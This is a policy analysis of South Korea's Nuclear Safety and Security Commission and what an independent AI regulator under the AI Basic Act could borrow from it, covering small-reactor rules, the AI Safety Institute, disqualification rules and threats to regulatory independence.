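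Nothing in this record can settle whether the commission has made reactors safer than the science ministry would have. The reform came in the same year as Fukushima, after which regulators in many countries tightened their rules, whether or not they had been reorganised. KINS did the technical work before and after the reform. Prosecutors, judges, a city councillor and anonymous informants were responsible for much of what looks like the new system's success, and they could have done the same under the old one.

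Counting violations doesn't help either, because a stricter regulator finds more of them. The forgeries continued under both regulators, and neither noticed until someone came forward. Even the 2013 shutdowns, the best evidence of a regulator willing to impose costs, are hard to credit to separation, because the science ministry had not been responsible for the electricity supply and might have ordered them too.

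### Rules for small reactors

The commission has mostly regulated large water-cooled reactors. Developers are now working on small modular reactors, which are partly built in factories and often use other coolants, such as molten salt, helium or liquid sodium. In February 2026, NSSC's *소형모듈원자로(SMR) 규제체계 구축 로드맵(안)* set out how the commission intends to prepare for them. The roadmap lists eight designs that may come up for approval in South Korea, several of which exist only as concepts.

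The current rules fit these designs badly. The most advanced is the i-SMR, a government-led project with four water-cooled modules in one plant, and the roadmap compares its aims with the law:

| Matter | Current rule | Aim of the i-SMR's developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency planning zone | Precautionary zone of 3–5 km, urgent-action zone of 20–30 km | Inside the site boundary |
| Licensed operators on duty | At least two for each reactor, so eight for four modules | Three for all four modules |

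The commission plans to change the law and issue a separate set of technical rules for small reactors in 2028, and to have the whole system ready by 2030. The new rules would describe what a safety feature has to achieve and leave more of the method to the applicant. For example, they might require a "functional barrier" against leaks instead of the sealed containment structure required now. An applicant could propose an alternative to a standard, but would have to prove it is at least as safe.

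The other main element is early review, in which KINS examines a design before a formal application. The commission wanted a legal basis for this by the end of 2026, and it has been trying early review on the i-SMR since September 2022. The developers submitted 21 technical reports and received written comments on each. They first listed 34 points where the design did not fit the existing rules, and the list has since shrunk to 12.

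The trial also had problems. The commission had set no minimum for how complete a design must be, and reviewing early drafts wasted some effort. Developers wanted binding approval of particular methods, which the law allowed only for a narrow range of topics. Even where the rules permitted an alternative to prescriptive standards, both developers and regulators were reluctant to use it because they were used to following the standards.

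Early review is attractive because changing a drawing is much cheaper than changing a half-built reactor, as Shin-Kori 5 and 6 showed. But it also brings the regulator closer to the people it regulates. The roadmap calls the approach the parallel development of regulation and design. The i-SMR review rests on an agreement between the commission and two ministries that promote nuclear power. After the formal application, a similar working group is to meet twice a year to follow progress and look for solutions. The commission held five consultations with the nuclear community, including KHNP and private developers, while preparing the roadmap. The roadmap's list of consultations names no residents' or environmental groups.

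None of this breaks the rule of separation, since the commissioners must still approve each design and can refuse. But refusing will be harder after their own experts have spent years helping the developer solve its problems. The safeguard would be to keep advice strictly separate from approval and to publish the advice as it is given. Starting in 2027, the commission plans to publish more about its early reviews.

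KINS's advanced-reactor group had 20 staff in September 2025, and the roadmap estimates that it needs another 30, ten for each new type of reactor.

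## What an AI regulator could take from the commission

South Korea now governs AI roughly as it governed nuclear research before 2011, with the same ministry promoting and regulating the technology. Under the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT must build up the AI industry, write the detailed rules and enforce them. Even before 2011, a different ministry ran the nuclear power programme, so promotion and regulation were more separate for nuclear power than they are for AI now.

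### Who regulates AI now

Most of the Act is about promoting AI. The January 2026 version, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) administers, has 17 articles on AI technology and industry and ten on ethics and trustworthiness.

Companies' duties under those ten articles are fairly light. Providers of generative AI must tell users they are dealing with AI and label realistic fake images, sound and video. Providers of "high-impact" AI, which includes AI in medical devices, loan decisions and nuclear facilities, need a risk management plan and human oversight (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). Developers must also assess and reduce the risks of any model that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, and report to the ministry. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework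 Act*, officials can inspect a company's premises, demand its data and order it to stop a practice.

| Task | Nuclear power | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion | Several ministries | Science ministry and a presidential council |
| Enforcement | NSSC | Science ministry |
| Technical testing | KINS, under the NSSC | AI Safety Institute, under the science ministry |
| Approval before use | NSSC | None under the AI Basic Act |
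| Largest financial penalty | 5 billion won (set in 2014) | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

The ministry suspended fines for at least the first year and plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking*. The press release for the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, in English translation, says that it "focused on promoting rather than regulating".

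The National AI Strategy Committee, chaired by the President, sits above the ministry. It approves the government's AI plan but can't inspect or fine anyone. When it recommends changing a law, the ministry responsible for that law has to draw up a plan to change it. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, a report by the American technology think tank ITIF, therefore calls the council a "de facto master regulator". But Chang Yeo-kyeong, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights in Seoul, says in Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* (2026) that the science ministry runs the council "almost entirely". Whichever view is right, the people who steer AI regulation are also trying to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

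The AI Safety Institute is the closest equivalent to KINS. It opened in November 2024 inside a state research laboratory, and the science minister is responsible for its operation, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The institute tests models and gives the evidence to companies and the government, who make the decisions. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, says it doesn't approve or stop releases. It also has no right to see a model before release, and Kim complained that companies don't invite the institute in just because it wants to run a test, according to *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026).

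The institute has tested models from the government's own programme to build Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. The same problem arose earlier with the research reactors, when the science ministry came close to inspecting itself.

### The minister's case for speed

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety measures could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, set out the government's position in a post four days later. He replied that South Korea could not risk slowing down, because a country that is still catching up is in a different position from one that leads. The post called for "speed responsibility", which means accelerating research and industrial use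 while fitting brakes that work, according to *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"* (안, 2026).

Bae has a point about catching up, since a Korean pause would do little to reduce the risks from American and Chinese models. But the post leaves out who should decide when to slow development. Under the Act, Bae makes that decision, and Bae's ministry is also preparing to build a frontier model.

Two weeks later the ministry set up a working group of officials and outsiders to prepare a national AI safety master plan, with work starting in October. According to Edaily's *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026), the plan aims to respond to new safety threats and to help the country become a top-three AI power. The IAEA's safety standard would bar a nuclear regulator from pursuing the second aim.

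### Other models for an AI regulator

Nobody seems to have proposed the NSSC as a model for regulating AI. The closest Korean proposal is from Jeon Chang-bae, head of a non-profit association for AI ethics. In December 2026, Jeon called for a national AI ethics committee under the Prime Minister's office, according to *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야* (박, 2026). The NSSC sits under the same office. Jeon criticized weak penalties and the government's late response to AI cheating in the university entrance exam.

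The better-known precedent for separation is American. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed it, and by the early 1970s critics thought it was too easy on the industry. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to an energy research agency. The oil crisis helped the law pass because it had made politicians want a stronger research agency. As in South Korea in 2011, some of the support for separation came from people who wanted more nuclear power.

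The IAEA is a more awkward example. South Korea's science ministry fell short of the IAEA's standard, but the agency has a double mandate too. Under its founding statute, it is meant to "accelerate and enlarge" the peaceful use of atomic energy and also to check that countries don't divert its help to weapons. This is less of a problem for the IAEA than for a ministry, because the IAEA licenses no reactors. The mandate was also a bargain in which countries accepted inspectors in return for help with the technology. When OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world might need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, they were interested in the inspections. Their suggestion offers little guidance on how a national regulator should relate to a ministry.

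In July 2026 American officials were instead considering a standing AI body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It would copy FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Government and industry would write the safety standards together, according to *美, AI 규제 상설 독립기구 만든다* (이, 2026). Such a body would have plenty of technical knowledge, but it would let the industry help write its own rules, which the NSSC's disqualification rule exists to prevent.

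### The argument over separation

Korean civil society groups have sought outside supervision of AI since at least 2021, when 120 of them asked for a national supervision system, according to APC, an international network of digital rights groups. Chang argues that AI policy should be social policy as well as industrial policy, and that it can't be while an industry-minded ministry leads it. For example, Chang says the science ministry and its affiliated agencies review assessments of how AI systems affect people's basic rights among themselves, without consulting the National Human Rights Commission. In January 2026, 17 groups objected that the government's draft AI plan lacked a democratic governance framework, according to MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026).

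Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee holds civil society meeting on AI Basic Society* describes the council's response, a meeting with several of the groups. A meeting lets critics be heard but doesn't change the ministry's powers. However, the critics' case, like the case against the old nuclear system, is mostly about structure. They have shown that the ministry has a conflict of interest, but not that it hid a safety finding or let a dangerous product through to help a company.

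Supporters of the present system say AI needs one law and one direction. Members of the National Assembly introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the entire previous four-year term. The council responded in November 2026 with a framework that gives priority to amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws over passing new ones (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said consistency would let companies plan and citizens feel safe.

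That is a fair argument against overlapping laws, but more than one body can enforce a single law. The Assembly could leave the text nearly as it is and have another body enforce the articles on inspections and fines. Chang replies that when one industry-focused ministry leads, consultation with other ministries becomes a formality.

Keeping promotion and regulation together has one advantage, which is that the government can reward companies for assessing and testing their products. Under the Act, public agencies that buy high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been through an impact assessment, and the ministry plans to help companies with the cost of testing. This is a small-scale version of the IAEA's bargain, in which countries accept safeguards and get help with nuclear technology. But a separate regulator could check the assessments while the ministry kept paying for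 them.

ITIF wants to divide AI regulation by sector. In its view, the health ministry understands medical AI and the financial regulator understands trading algorithms, while a central body would have "broad but shallow expertise". South Korea already does some of this, in that a company that meets similar duties under another law counts as having met them under the AI Basic Act. The science ministry consulted the NSSC, among other regulators, on the arrangement. But a general-purpose model belongs to no sector. If it helps someone write a computer virus, neither the health ministry nor the financial regulator is responsible. ITIF's answer is to have the AI Safety Institute test models already in use and publish what it finds, so even regulation by sector needs a central body with technical skill.

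Some politicians would combine promotion and regulation in the nuclear field too, at least for AI. A bill of October 2026 would both support the development of AI for nuclear plants and set safety rules for it, according to 박 (2026), in *이진숙 의원, 원전 AI 개발·안전관리 특별법 발의*. It would also require independent verification of high-risk AI, so its sponsor evidently thinks one law can serve both purposes if somebody else checks the AI.

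Industry worries most about the burden of being regulated at all. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, notes that 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups surveyed in December 2025 did not feel ready to comply with the Act. A new regulator might be stricter, but it might also help Korean firms sell abroad, which was one of the arguments for an independent nuclear regulator in 2011. Kim Myung-joo wants other countries to accept the institute's test results so that companies don't have to repeat the tests. Foreign governments would have more reason to trust those results if they came from a body with no stake in the sale.

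### The commission's parts, one by one

The AI counterpart would be a commission that took over the science ministry's powers to inspect, issue orders and impose fines, along with the AI Safety Institute, as the NSSC took over KINS. Deciding where to place it is harder than it was for nuclear safety, because the President chairs the council that promotes AI. Reporting to the President gave the NSSC rank in 2011. An AI commission under the Prime Minister's office would have lower rank but be a little further from the officials who promote the technology.

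Making the regulator a separate agency doesn't guarantee it resources, either. Nuclear promotion had about 5.2 times the budget of nuclear safety regulation in 2022, and would have 10.3 times as much under the government's proposal for 2027, according to a lawmaker's analysis in *이재명정부, 원자력 진흥 vs 규제 예산→10.3배로 커져* (정, 2026). Separation also doesn't keep the regulator out of promotion. In August 2026 the NSSC signed an agreement with the industry ministry to support reactor exports by helping buyers such as Vietnam set up their own safety regulation, according to *K-원전 '팀코리아' 가동…규제협력·SMR 쌍끌이로 글로벌 수출 정조준* (안, 2026). Teaching other countries to regulate is useful, but doing it to help sell reactors is a step back towards the pre-2011 system. An AI regulator's founding law should rule out this kind of sales support.

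A levy on developers could protect the regulator's budget. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that industry pay for the American body. But a levy gives the regulator a stake in the industry's growth, so the Assembly would need to set the rate itself and not leave it to be negotiated with the companies.

**Fixed terms** are easy to copy because they need only a few lines of law. Over a three-year term, however, a commissioner's knowledge of AI would quickly become outdated, especially if most members worked part-time, as they do at the NSSC. Full-time members with staggered terms would suit AI better. The law should also let members stay until their successors arrive, because vacancies at the NSSC can change which side has enough votes.

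The NSSC's disqualification rule would work badly for an AI regulator if it were copied word for word. Its three-year bar applies to people from any "user of nuclear energy". The nearest equivalent in the AI Basic Act is an "AI business operator", which includes companies and public bodies that offer services using somebody else's AI. A rule that broad could exclude the staff of many hospitals, banks and universities.

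Even a rule limited to developers would exclude many of the best-qualified people, because the leading experts work for those firms. Bae ran LG's AI research arm and Ha led AI work at Naver, the internet company, until both joined the government in mid-2025. A three-year bar would keep them off a regulator until mid-2028. That may well be right for people at their level, but it makes little sense for an academic who once had a small grant from a developer. A better rule would cover recent jobs with major developers and contracts with them above a set value. It would also address shareholdings, which matter far more in private AI firms than at state-owned KHNP. Someone should also check candidates before they take office, as Kang Jung-min's resignation showed.

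South Korea already has a technical institute for AI, the AI Safety Institute, so the remaining questions are whom it should answer to and what it should be allowed to see. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS) gets an operator's full safety analysis because no reactor can run without a permit, whereas the AI Safety Institute has to ask developers for information. A legal right to test the largest models before release would help it more than a new name or larger offices.

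Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The Act applies to them if they affect Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in the country, but their models and engineers are abroad. South Korea can restrict a service that Koreans use, but it can't easily make a company in California hand over an unreleased model, which is why Kim talks about gaining access through diplomacy as well as law.

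Kim also wants private specialists to do much of the testing, since judging whether a model can help someone make chemical weapons takes different skills from judging whether it is addictive for teenagers. This is sensible, but the nuclear industry's forged cable tests came from a private testing company. The institute would need to repeat some of the tests itself, without warning, and developers should not choose their tester.

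The NSSC's greatest power is licensing reactors before they operate, and it is also the hardest to transfer to AI. A reactor's design stays mostly the same for decades, and the commission can compare a calculated radiation dose with a legal limit. AI has no agreed equivalent of that limit. Regulators can use the computing power used in training as a rough guide to which models deserve attention, but as ITIF points out, it doesn't reliably predict risk. A review as long as the four years KINS spent on Kori-3 and Kori-4 would also outlast several generations of AI models.

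A model's behaviour also depends on what people connect it to after release. Yoon Hye-seon, a law professor at Hanyang University, argues that review before release can't control the risks of AI that acts on its own. Yoon proposes graded licences for AI developers and identifiers, like car number plates, for autonomous AI (정, 2026, *연구개발자엔 면허증, AI엔 번호판…'행동하는 AI' 시대 제도 혁신 필요*). If the licences covered researchers, they would go further than the reactor rules, which license control room operators but not everyone who helps with a design.

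Some control before release is still possible. In the summer of 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI made large changes to another before release at the government's request. Both companies complained that the measures were disproportionate, which is an argument for written standards and deadlines, which case-by-case intervention lacks. For South Korea, a short mandatory test of the most capable models, with a power to impose conditions or order a service to stop, seems more realistic than a full licence. The regulator has to be able to stop a release early, because its mistakes get harder to undo with time, as the courts found with two half-built reactors, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

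The science ministry could start publishing minutes now, without a new law or a new body. They could show how it decides whether a system is high-impact, who took part, and what the AI Safety Institute advised. The ministry would withhold trade secrets and test results that would help an attacker. The NSSC has similar secrets about the protection of nuclear material and still publishes its commissioners' arguments. An AI regulator should improve on the NSSC by publishing its experts' findings before the decision, while outsiders can still point out a mistake.

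### How separation can come undone

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how far a regulator can lose its independence without being merged back into a ministry. The NRC's formal protections are stronger than the NSSC's. Its five commissioners serve five-year terms, no more than three may come from one party, and the law lets the President remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

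In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to send their important draft rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of old ones within a year. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without citing any of the legal grounds for removal.

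Trump's supporters made the serious complaint that the NRC had become so slow that it was preventing construction. The May order pointed out that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had gone into commercial operation. Congress had made a milder version of this criticism in 2024, with support from both parties, when it told the NRC to update its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. An independent regulator can be too slow, and deadlines are a legitimate remedy. Removing a commissioner without cause is different, because the remaining commissioners learn that their jobs depend on agreeing with the President.

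The 1974 law that separated US nuclear regulation from promotion is still in force, and the NRC still issues the licences. An AI regulator would probably face government pressure to move faster sooner than the NRC did, since governments are in more of a hurry for AI than they were for reactors. South Korea's National Assembly could create an AI regulator by ordinary law, but it could also weaken it by ordinary law, as it did to the NSSC when it lowered the commission's rank in 2013.
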